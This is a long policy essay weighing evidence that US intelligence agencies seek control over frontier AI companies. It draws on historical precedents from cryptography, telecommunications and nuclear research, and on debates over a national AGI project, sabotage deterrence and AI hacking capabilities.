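The strongest evidence available in 2026 was of the first kind. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, treats Executive Order 14409 and the export controls on Anthropic as the clearest signs yet that the government was making access to frontier AI a matter of national security. That is a fair reading of the government as a whole, but the export controls came from the Commerce Department, and the executive order gives the NSA only voluntary access. These documents show that the state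 was willing to take control and that an intelligence agency gained better access.

Most of the evidence that the agencies themselves want control comes from lower down the list. Andreessen and Horowitz are named witnesses, but they described the views of officials outside the intelligence agencies. Snowden inferred a wish for control from an appointment, and Thompson from motive and power. The reports from May and December 2026 are about the intelligence agencies, but they rely on anonymous sources.

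### A worked example with invented numbers

Arithmetic can make the ranking more precise. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a reader initially assigns a 20% probability to the claim that the NSA has a policy of seeking release authority over frontier models. The odds are then 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. For each new piece of evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

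Suppose an AI company now appoints a former NSA director to its board, and that the chance of this was 30% if the claim is true and 20% if it is false, because companies also hire such people for their expertise. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375, or a probability of 27% (0.375 / 1.375).

Next, a document comes to light in which the NSA asks a company to stop a line of research. If the chance of such a request was 40% if the claim is true and 5% if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

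People who disagree about the NSA will mostly disagree about that 5%, the chance that an agency that cared only about cyber defense would make the same request. Someone who put that chance at 20% would use a likelihood ratio of 2 and end up at 43%.

A newspaper story about a request is weaker evidence than the document itself. Suppose such a story appears half the time when there was a request, and 5% of the time when there was none, because sources misunderstand or exaggerate. With the original figures of 40% and 5%, the likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 3.2, and the reader's probability ends up at 54% instead of 75%.

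If two more outlets repeat the story without finding sources of their own, the probability should stay at about 54%. A reader who multiplies the odds by 3.2 for each of the three articles gets 92%, but only by counting the same sources three times. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) and Defense One both credited the Washington Post for the plan for a bigger intelligence role, so the three articles are largely one piece of evidence. Defense One did have several sources of its own for another fact, that the NSA was testing Mythos, and that deserves separate weight.

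Andreessen's story has also been repeated. He told it on two podcasts, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, promoted a clip of it in March 2026, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026). Sacks was not reporting a meeting of his own. Horowitz's account should count as partly separate because he describes a particular exchange, but he and Andreessen are partners who had the same interests and plenty of time to talk.

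### Secrecy, and what would count against the claim

Nobody has published an NSA plan to control AI companies, but this is only weak evidence that there is none, because intelligence agencies keep secrets well and governments have hidden large programs for years. Suppose the probability of seeing no published plan is 0.8 if one exists and 0.95 if none does. The second figure is below 1 because someone might leak a forged or misread document. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.95, or about 0.84, which would lower a 20% probability that a plan exists to about 17%, and a 75% probability to about 72%.

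Believers sometimes treat silence as a sign that the agency is hiding something. That would be right only if silence were more likely with a plan than without one, which is hard to believe. On the same invented numbers, a leak would have a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.05, or 4, and would raise the probability of a plan from 20% to 50%. Anyone who would raise their estimate that much after a leak has to lower it slightly when none appears. Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they treat the lack of a leak as a refutation.

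The claim becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters count every outcome in its favor, treating a company's cooperation as surrender, its resistance as a sign that it is under attack, and any denial as a cover story. Supporters can also protect the claim by changing its terms, so that an order from the commerce secretary counts as the work of "the intelligence agencies", or a seat on a board as "control". They can make the claim testable by saying in advance which agency wants the power to make which decision, and by when the evidence should appear. For example, they could predict that by the end of 2027 the NSA will have tried to stop the release of a model over its developer's objections.

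Several findings would count against the idea that the NSA wants control:

- Internal documents, released by a court or Congress, show that senior NSA officials discussed release authority and decided not to seek it.
- The agency supports a law that gives the final decision on releases to a civilian body or a court.
- A company rejects an NSA request, and the agency neither cuts it off nor asks another department to punish it.
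- Requests for delays end when the owners of vulnerable systems have made their repairs, even though the model would still be useful for spying.
- The NSA regularly tells software makers about the flaws it finds with unreleased models, including flaws that it could have exploited.
- Former officials with direct knowledge, and no remaining ties to the agency or the companies, say under oath that the agency wanted only access.

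Aschenbrenner's forecast needs a different test because it is about what the government will do, not what intelligence agencies want. If the government has no AGI project by the end of 2028, he was wrong about the date.

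## How governments controlled cryptography, nuclear research and telephone data

Few internal documents have become public about what intelligence agencies wanted from AI companies between 2024 and 2026. Many more records are public about older technologies. Historians inside the NSA and the CIA wrote candid accounts of what their agencies had done, congressional committees questioned officials, and a secret court eventually released some of its files.

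### The 56-bit key

Until the 1970s, governments had a near monopoly on serious cryptography. Then banks began to move money by computer, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) sought a single cipher that federal agencies could use for unclassified data. IBM submitted the best candidate. The bureau had the NSA check it, and in 1977 it became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

NSA staff disagreed about whether to help with the standard at all, according to Johnson (1998) in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an internal history that the NSA has partly declassified. A good standard would protect American banks, but foreign governments could adopt it too. Once the staff had decided to help, they discussed how to limit the damage. One attraction of a single standard was that it might drive other ciphers off the market and leave the agency fewer to worry about.

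The other way to limit the damage was to shorten the key, the string of binary digits that determines how a cipher scrambles a message. Someone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the work. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) found from declassified documents that the NSA tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56, which left about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed that a machine costing $200,000 could break DES in 56 hours, according to MIT CSAIL's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)*. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would have taken about 20 months and a 48-bit key 13 minutes.

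Critics also suspected that the NSA had built in a secret way to read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design. In a 1979 speech, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, went further and called the charge that the agency had intervened to weaken the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs considers this misleading, and it was misleading about the key size.

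The agency's influence on the rest of the design was probably benign. IBM kept some of its design criteria secret at the NSA's request. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that these criteria had protected DES against an attack that academics discovered only around 1990. The resulting cipher resisted clever attacks, but a rich enough government could break it by trying every key. Inman later said the aim had been privacy against anyone except "a country with a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes".

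IBM formally made the decision about the key, but it had little reason to resist because the bureau relied on the NSA to certify the cipher. Users could also get around the limit on key length by running the cipher three times. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard* notes that this gave an effective key of 112 or 168 bits, which the bureau knew but did not stress in public.

### Secrecy orders and Inman's campaign

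In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The NSA then "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public", Johnson writes. One proposal was to treat research papers as arms exports. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, warning that papers at its next symposium might need government approval. The Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone. Johnson agrees, but adds that Meyer had been pushing the idea within the agency, which was considering it along with several others. The symposium went ahead and nobody was prosecuted, though Hellman presented his students' papers for them on a lawyer's advice.

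The NSA did have one real power over outside inventors. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must order an applicant to keep an invention secret if the head of a defense agency believes disclosure would harm national security. In the spring of 1978 the NSA used this power against George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and against Carl Nicolai and fellow inventors in Seattle, who hoped to sell a cheap voice scrambler. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the letter to Davida threatened two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but gave no reason, time limit or means of appeal.

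The inventors protested publicly, and the government lifted both orders within months. Inman called the order against Davida a "bureaucratic error", because the material had already appeared in print. He had personally approved the order against Nicolai. The NSA's research staff and its communications security staff had both opposed that order, according to an internal article quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the agency told the inventors in October that the dangers "were less severe than originally perceived".

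Most people who receive a secrecy order do not get such a quick reversal. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and that inventors had filed only about one claim for compensation for every thousand orders. The act is still in use, and a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirms that the commissioner must issue an order when an agency head makes the necessary finding. At the end of September 2024, 6,471 orders were in force, up from 5,915 four years earlier, according to the Patent Office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent count of 6,543, with 18 orders against private inventors in fiscal year 2025. The Navy sponsored 168 of the 356 new orders in fiscal year 2024 and the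 NSA only two, so secrecy orders are now mainly a tool of the armed forces. They apply only to people who seek a patent, so an AI company can avoid them by keeping its methods to itself.

In 1978 Inman gave the first press interview by an NSA director, and in January 1979 the first public speech by one. He argued that the government had too little control over private cryptography, and indicated that the NSA would like authority similar to what the Atomic Energy Commission had over nuclear secrets. The head of his legal team drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the spread of sensitive research for up to five years, with prison sentences for violators. Johnson calls it "basically dead on arrival", because both Congress and the Carter administration wanted fewer restrictions on trade and research. Even so, this is much better evidence of an agency seeking control than anything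 available about AI, because the director asked for power over publication and his own lawyer put the request in writing.

When the bill failed, Inman turned to persuasion. A study group under the American Council on Education, which included the NSA's general counsel, proposed that authors submitting cryptography papers to a journal also send them to the NSA. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two of whom the NSA's director would choose. Authors could also ignore the request or never send the paper. Davida, who was in the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

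By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and found problems with two, which the parties resolved. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" because cryptography had gained so many uses. The arrangement resembles the voluntary previews of AI models in 2026, but a professor usually had less to lose by declining than an AI company does.

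The agency also tried to influence research through grants. In 1980 it offered to fund work by Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, who had applied to the National Science Foundation for a grant. Adleman refused because he feared the NSA would classify the results. The foundation paid for the work instead, but he had to let it review any results that might need classifying, which could delay publication by up to 60 days.

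### Exports, Clipper and a suspect standard

Export controls were more effective. Encryption products were on the list of munitions that companies could sell abroad only with a license from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. In the mid-1990s most products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the list, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Trying every possible 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many attempts as trying every 40-bit key. Some companies also sold the weaker version in the United States to avoid making two products, so the controls affected Americans too.

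Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed an arms dealer's license. He sued in 1995. A federal district judge ruled that computer code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a government bar on speech before publication. A panel of the appeals court agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court ruled again, so the case left no binding precedent from the appeals court.

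By then the NSA itself supported looser export rules, as *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) points out. Foreign competition had weakened the case for the old rules. Johnson cites a 1994 study that counted 1,952 products in 33 countries.

The White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls, on April 16, 1993 as part of "a voluntary program" (quoted in ACM 1994). The chip used a strong cipher with an 80-bit key that the NSA had designed. Two government agencies would each hold half of a number that unlocked the chip, and they would hand over the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen. Users would get better encryption than DES in exchange for trusting the government with the means to decrypt their calls. Few people wanted this, and foreign buyers had no reason to. In 1994 Matt Blaze of Bell Labs showed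 that a user could get the encryption while defeating the government's access. The administration gave up on the chip within a few years.

Encryption depends on random numbers, because someone who can predict them can reconstruct the keys. In 2006 the US standards agency, NIST, approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen the points could know a secret number linking them, and could use it to predict the generator's future output after seeing a short stretch of it.

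In September 2013 the New York Times reported, based on documents from Snowden, that the NSA appeared to have engineered the weakness. Three months later Reuters reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product. NIST advised people to stop using the generator and later removed it from its standard. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency has the secret number, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason to pay a company to use such a slow and suspect generator.

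### The company that the CIA owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, had secretly owned the company. The two news organizations had obtained internal histories written by both agencies. The Post's account, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, describes how American control grew over two decades.

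In 1951 Boris Hagelin, the founder of the cipher-machine company Crypto AG, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The United States compensated him for lost sales. In 1967 the company introduced an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Hagelin was nearing 80 by then, and the CIA worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND bought it for about $5.75 million, using shell companies set up by a Liechtenstein law firm to hide their ownership. They owned equal shares until 1994, when the CIA became the sole owner, according to the Crypto Museum.

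The agencies had a say in hiring, the design of the machines and which countries to sell to. Friendly governments got secure machines, while others got versions whose messages the NSA could sometimes read in seconds. At times in the 1980s, Crypto's machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, because they suspected the company's links to the West. The CIA sold the company's assets in 2018.

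This is the clearest known case of intelligence agencies taking full control of a technology company. It would be hard to repeat with OpenAI or Anthropic, because agencies could not hide the purchase behind a Liechtenstein law firm. The 1950s arrangement would be easier to copy, since it needed only a founder willing to limit sales quietly and an agency willing to pay.

### Telegrams, telephone records and Yahoo

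The NSA wanted access to the messages that communications companies carried. In 1945, the Army's codebreakers persuaded the main American telegraph companies to let them see most international telegrams, a practice that had begun as wartime censorship. The NSA later took over the program, called SHAMROCK, which ran until 1975, when Senate investigators exposed it. According to the hearing record of the Church Committee (1975), only three NSA officials had substantial knowledge of the program.

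After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA collected records of most Americans' telephone calls, including who had called whom and for how long. It acted at first on the president's authority and, from 2006, under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. The Guardian published one of the orders, to a Verizon company, in June 2013. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not allow the program, and Congress replaced it a few weeks later.

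In 2007 the government made a related demand of Yahoo, directing it to hand over the communications of certain people abroad without a separate warrant for each. Yahoo challenged the directive before the secret court and lost in 2008. The government then threatened it with a fine of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo complied while it appealed. It lost the appeal too, and could not tell its users about any of this. In June 2013, Snowden's documents revealed PRISM, the program through which the NSA obtained data from Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and others. The threatened fine became public only in September 2014, when the government declassified court files.

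Yahoo had to hand over the data, but it still decided what services to offer and to whom. The telegraph and telephone companies also kept running their own businesses. These programs are good evidence that the NSA will use compulsion and secrecy to get access to data, but it showed little interest in managing the companies.

### The atomic monopoly

Congress imposed the widest control through a public law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's nuclear weapons, its fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made this material. Private companies could run these plants as contractors but could not own them.

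The act also created a category called restricted data, which covered almost everything about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power. This information was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never seen a government document, and it stayed secret until the commission released it. People call this "born secret" or "born classified". Officials once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen, according to a Science article quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations.

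The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under license and let cleared employees see restricted data. Congress wanted civilian nuclear power, and companies would not invest in reactors they could not own. The government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years. Information about nuclear weapons is still "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it is created. Whether such a rule could apply to an AI model is a separate legal question.

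Intelligence agencies were not the main force behind government control of nuclear research. The US government had built the atomic bomb itself, so in 1946 it was keeping a monopoly it already had. By contrast, a US takeover of AI would mean taking the technology from companies that had paid for it.

### How far the precedents carry over to AI

The NSA sought control most persistently when other people's use of a technology would damage its own work. It tried to limit ciphers because it could no longer read foreign governments' messages once they adopted good ones. When it needed data from a company, access was enough. Frontier models could fit either case, depending on whether the agency wants to use them or fears what others will do with them. The reported request to pause encryption research in 2026 looks more like the NSA's earlier effort to limit ciphers.

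The known cases are a poor guide to how often agencies seek control. Some successful operations must still be secret, since Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden for 50 years. Routine disclosure is also slow. A reader of Schneier noticed that the NSA took from 2009 to 2021 to finish answering a request for files on 1970s cryptography. Cases where an agency left a technology alone are also easy to overlook, because nobody writes exposés about them. Johnson records that the NSA bought so many of its codebreaking machines from commercial firms in the 1970s that an outside panel complained, but few people would think to list that as a precedent.

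The NSA also overestimated the danger. Inman had expected foreign governments to adopt the new ciphers quickly, but they did so slowly, and the agency lost less than he had feared. Although he had full access to classified information as director, he had given too little weight to what the public would need. By 2014 he was worried about the theft of American secrets, including designs for the F-35 fighter, and said he would now want to know how soon strong encryption could be available to protect companies.

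Open research and commerce defeated many controls on cryptography, partly because the work was cheap. Diffie and Hellman needed little equipment, and Bernstein's program fitted on a few pages. Frontier AI is closer to nuclear technology in this respect. A government can find the data centers and restrict the supply of chips, much as it once controlled uranium.

Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually easy to supervise because it had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject well. Many more people work on AI, but the leading companies already keep much of their best research secret, so officials need to persuade a few executives instead of hundreds of professors.

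Governments find it harder to control a technology that civilians use. In 1946 there was no nuclear power industry to object to a government monopoly. Inman recalled that in the early years of public cryptography there was "a supply but no demand", and the voluntary review collapsed once businesses needed encryption. Businesses already depend on AI and would oppose a rule that took it away.

Finished models also spread more like encryption software than like uranium. Once a company such as Z.ai publishes a model's weights, people abroad can copy them as easily as they copied programs like Bernstein's. A government therefore has a much better chance of controlling who trains the next frontier model than of recalling one whose weights are already public.

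## The argument that frontier AI is a strategic weapon

In 1946 Congress made nuclear technology a government monopoly because of what the bomb could do. Many people who expect state control of AI, or want it, reason in much the same way. Their argument has five steps:

1. Frontier AI will soon give whoever leads in it a decisive military or intelligence advantage.
2. A lead of a few months will be enough to matter.
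3. Companies cannot keep the technology from foreign spies.
4. No state leaves such a weapon in private hands.
5. So the state will take control of frontier AI.

This argument is a forecast. Replacing "will" with "should" in the last line would turn it into advice, but the first four lines do not justify that change, because states often do predictable things that are unwise. The advice needs a further premise, for example that the government would handle the technology better than the companies.

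Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* fairly puts it. In Situational Awareness he calls his main point "not normative, but descriptive", and says that The Project, his name for the government effort, is inevitable but may not turn out well. Yet he also writes that "we will need the government" and that no other option is sane. He connects the forecast to the recommendation by arguing that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so early, before spies have taken everything worth protecting. That is reasonable advice for people who already accept the forecast, but it gives nobody else a reason to want a takeover.

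### Three plans for a national project

Aschenbrenner expects the companies to agree more or less voluntarily, without a seizure, to merge into a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. The government would deal with the venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders, since Congress as a whole did not know about the original Manhattan Project. Companies would later sell civilian versions of the technology, as Boeing sold the 707 after building bombers.

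Aschenbrenner gives several reasons why private companies should not build superintelligence alone. A chief executive in command of one might be able to overthrow the government. Competition would push companies to skip safety work, and only a government could organize allies or enforce limits on other countries. But he thinks security alone is almost enough to make the case, because no company could withstand Chinese intelligence if stealing model weights became its top priority. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment firm focused on AGI (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024), so he has a financial interest in rapid progress, though not obviously in a government takeover.

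The best-known official proposal came in November 2024, in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which puts an order ahead of almost all others. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with industry and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The plan is much milder than its name suggests, because it would give the companies money and priority, and neither measure would give officials a say over what the companies released.

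The commission gave little evidence that the United States needed to hurry. It found that the country led in AI models and total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, in advanced chips. Kuiken answered that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. That may be a sensible precaution, but no evidence about China could count against it. The commission also defined AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" people and that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task. These are different standards, so it would be hard to tell when the program had succeeded. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of such a system, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had it than the Chinese government, but he did not explain how either would control it.

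*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives the most weight to spying. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security. They spent a year on the report and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who toured a data center with them. One operator described an attack, costing $20,000 to $30,000, that would put a $2 billion facility out of action for at least six months, though the report redacts the method. The brothers also found that data centers depend on parts from China, and that a single Taiwanese company makes 70% of the chips that monitor and manage servers.

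They conclude that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. If so, the United States has no real lead, because whatever its companies discover may reach the Chinese military before it reaches the American one. A national project would need to delay China's progress and secure American research before continuing toward superintelligence. The Department of Energy would probably oversee it with support from the NSA, the CIA and others. Most of the officials and experts they spoke to doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so companies would build the AI and their investors would share in the profits. The brothers want much of the security work to go ahead even without a national project.

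Readers cannot check much of this, since many of the sources are anonymous and the text is heavily redacted. But the report also cites public cases that show companies do lose secrets to China. For example, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers obtained a key to data on Microsoft's cloud.

Governments lose secrets too. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, which was under military guard. The threat of spying is a good reason for better security, which the NSA can help private companies provide. It becomes a reason for state control only if companies won't accept the drawbacks of that security. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that this was the real problem, because a company that slowed down to protect itself would fall behind, while one with poor security could expect only a light punishment.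 Even then, a security standard that bound every company would remove the disadvantage of being careful and leave the companies in charge of what they build and sell.

### The reply that a project would invite sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that superintelligence could decide the balance of power, and this is why they oppose a Manhattan Project for it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that China would have a strong reason to stop such a project. If it succeeded, the United States could dominate China for good, and if the Americans lost control of the system, China would suffer along with everyone else. The United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese project.

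A rival could start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They hope the threat of sabotage would deter either side from racing to build superintelligence.

The Harris brothers also expect sabotage, but they think a private company would attract it as well once it got close. The disagreement is about what would provoke China. If China would react to what an American data center could do, who owns it matters little, and the objection does not favor private companies. If China would react to declared intentions, a program that Congress founded to win a race would be more dangerous than the same computers owned by a private company. Both probably matter, so the objection is strongest against a public crash program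 and much weaker against security rules or a government veto over releases.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that this kind of deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects were very hard to hack or sabotage, because the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. Gladstone's plan would move in that direction, since it calls for data centers that can withstand attack. A country that could no longer slow its rival quietly would have to accept defeat or risk a war. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics of the scheme that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built an insurmountable lead. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that the task is to add measures that keep them stable.

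### What Mythos showed

When Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024, the claim of a decisive advantage was mostly extrapolation. Better evidence came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, along with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could fix their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk.

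Anthropic had an interest in making its product sound formidable, but outside tests confirmed much of what it claimed. The British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, which it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the news site Digit.

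Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the most careful review of the public evidence, separates finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, into one index and plotted models' scores over time. In April, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

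Epoch was less sure about finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, software already checked heavily with AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its practical advantage may have been raising fewer false alarms than earlier models and better judging which flaws were serious.

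All this is good evidence that frontier models are valuable to intelligence agencies, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks by June. The evidence that the models give a decisive military advantage is weaker. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, which would require new weapons as well as better hacking. Models have improved since Epoch's review, so its figures understate what they can do now. But defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, so a hacking model gives one country a large advantage only while others lack it or are slow to repair their flaws.

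On June 22, 2026, the cybersecurity chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that they expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. The signatories included the NSA's cybersecurity director, so this was an official judgment from inside an intelligence agency. Most of the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), however, is ordinary advice to company boards, such as installing updates faster, replacing old systems and limiting access, and the chiefs acknowledged that "these actions are not new". Their warning supports the view that more dangerous hacking tools were close, but they named no AI company and did not propose that governments take control of any or keep such tools to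 themselves.

### How much a few months are worth

A six-month lead would not normally decide a war. The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but in that time it could not keep the Soviets from dominating Eastern Europe.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI will speed up its own development. He expects automated researchers to fit about ten years of progress into one. At that rate, a country six months ahead would have models five years better by today's pace, and its rival might face weapons it did not understand. People who disagree about the value of a short lead therefore mostly disagree about how fast AI can improve AI. Some speedup is already plausible, since insiders told the Harrises that AI was writing as much as half of their company's code in February 2025. But code is only part of research, which also needs computing power and time for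 experiments.

The American lead in publicly available models was short in 2026. In June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 alongside GPT-5.5 on a leaderboard, and that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run. A month earlier, Axios had treated GPT-5.5 as one of the two frontier models. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were Chinese and still some months behind the best American models.

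These comparisons could mislead in either direction. They cover general ability and coding, while Mythos stood out in hacking. They also leave out unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers might well have very good private models. Part of China's progress may depend on American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers.

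A short lead makes state control more urgent if months matter, because the United States has little time to act. But it also weakens the argument for control. If rivals keep catching up within months, the leader may never have a decisive advantage to protect, unless the speedup begins while it is still ahead. State control could lengthen the lead by stopping theft and copying, but it could also give customers a reason to go to other suppliers. After the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised a system that switches between publicly available models as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

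### Objections to treating AI as a weapon

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang replied that a billion people have Nvidia's chips and that he recommends them to his family, but would not recommend an atomic bomb to anybody. He called the analogy "stupid," according to Tom's Hardware. Zuhair, in *No One Needs Atomic Bombs, Everyone Needs AI*, reports a similar remark in support of every country having its own AI infrastructure. Huang also argues that US policy on chips for China risks losing developers and technical standards to competitors, according to The Transcript Desk's *Jensen Huang*.

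Huang sells the chips, so he has an obvious reason to say this. Amodei has an interest too, since export controls hold back his Chinese competitors. Huang is right about most chips and most uses of AI, but a model that can hack into power stations is dangerous even if a billion people use related products to write email. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which flourished once the government had reserved the weapons for itself.

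That reply works only if someone can separate the military product from the civilian one. Boeing can sell passenger jets to airlines and stealth fighters only to the government because they are different aircraft. A frontier model is closer to being both. Programmers need it to find and test flaws in their own software, and attackers need the same skill. Companies can add safeguards that block some requests, as Anthropic did for the public version of Mythos 5, but the model still has the capability that makes it a weapon. A government that reserved the most capable models for itself would also keep the best programming tools from businesses.

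The claim that no state leaves a strategic weapon in private hands is nearly true of finished weapons. American companies, for example, make parts for nuclear warheads but may not own a complete one. But the claim is false of many technologies with military uses, including encryption, aircraft and satellites. Governments license, buy and restrict these technologies without running the companies that make them.

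Another difficulty for the argument is that models are easy to copy. Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models to trail by a couple of years, and thought they would do little harm with that lag. The gap in 2026 was much shorter. According to Epoch, the security startup AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. Supporters of state control can answer that a weapon that spreads easily needs tighter control, but for models already online, domestic control mainly changes what Americans may use.

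Talk of a weapon may also help create the predicted race. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and the fear helped justify a large buildup. The Soviets turned out to have only a handful of long-range missiles, far fewer than the United States. Something similar could happen with AI. China announced an AI investment of 1 trillion yuan within days of the announcement of Stargate, an American data center project led by OpenAI. The Harrises treat this as a sign that China is already racing, but it could equally be a reaction to Stargate, and the timing alone doesn't show which. They concede that a national project would encourage China to speed up, but they think China is already pushing about as hard as it can. If they are wrong about that, an openly declared race would make the danger worse.

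### Frontier AI and nuclear weapons compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium | Training needs many advanced chips, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing |
| Cost | The government paid for the first bombs | Private investors pay for most of the work |
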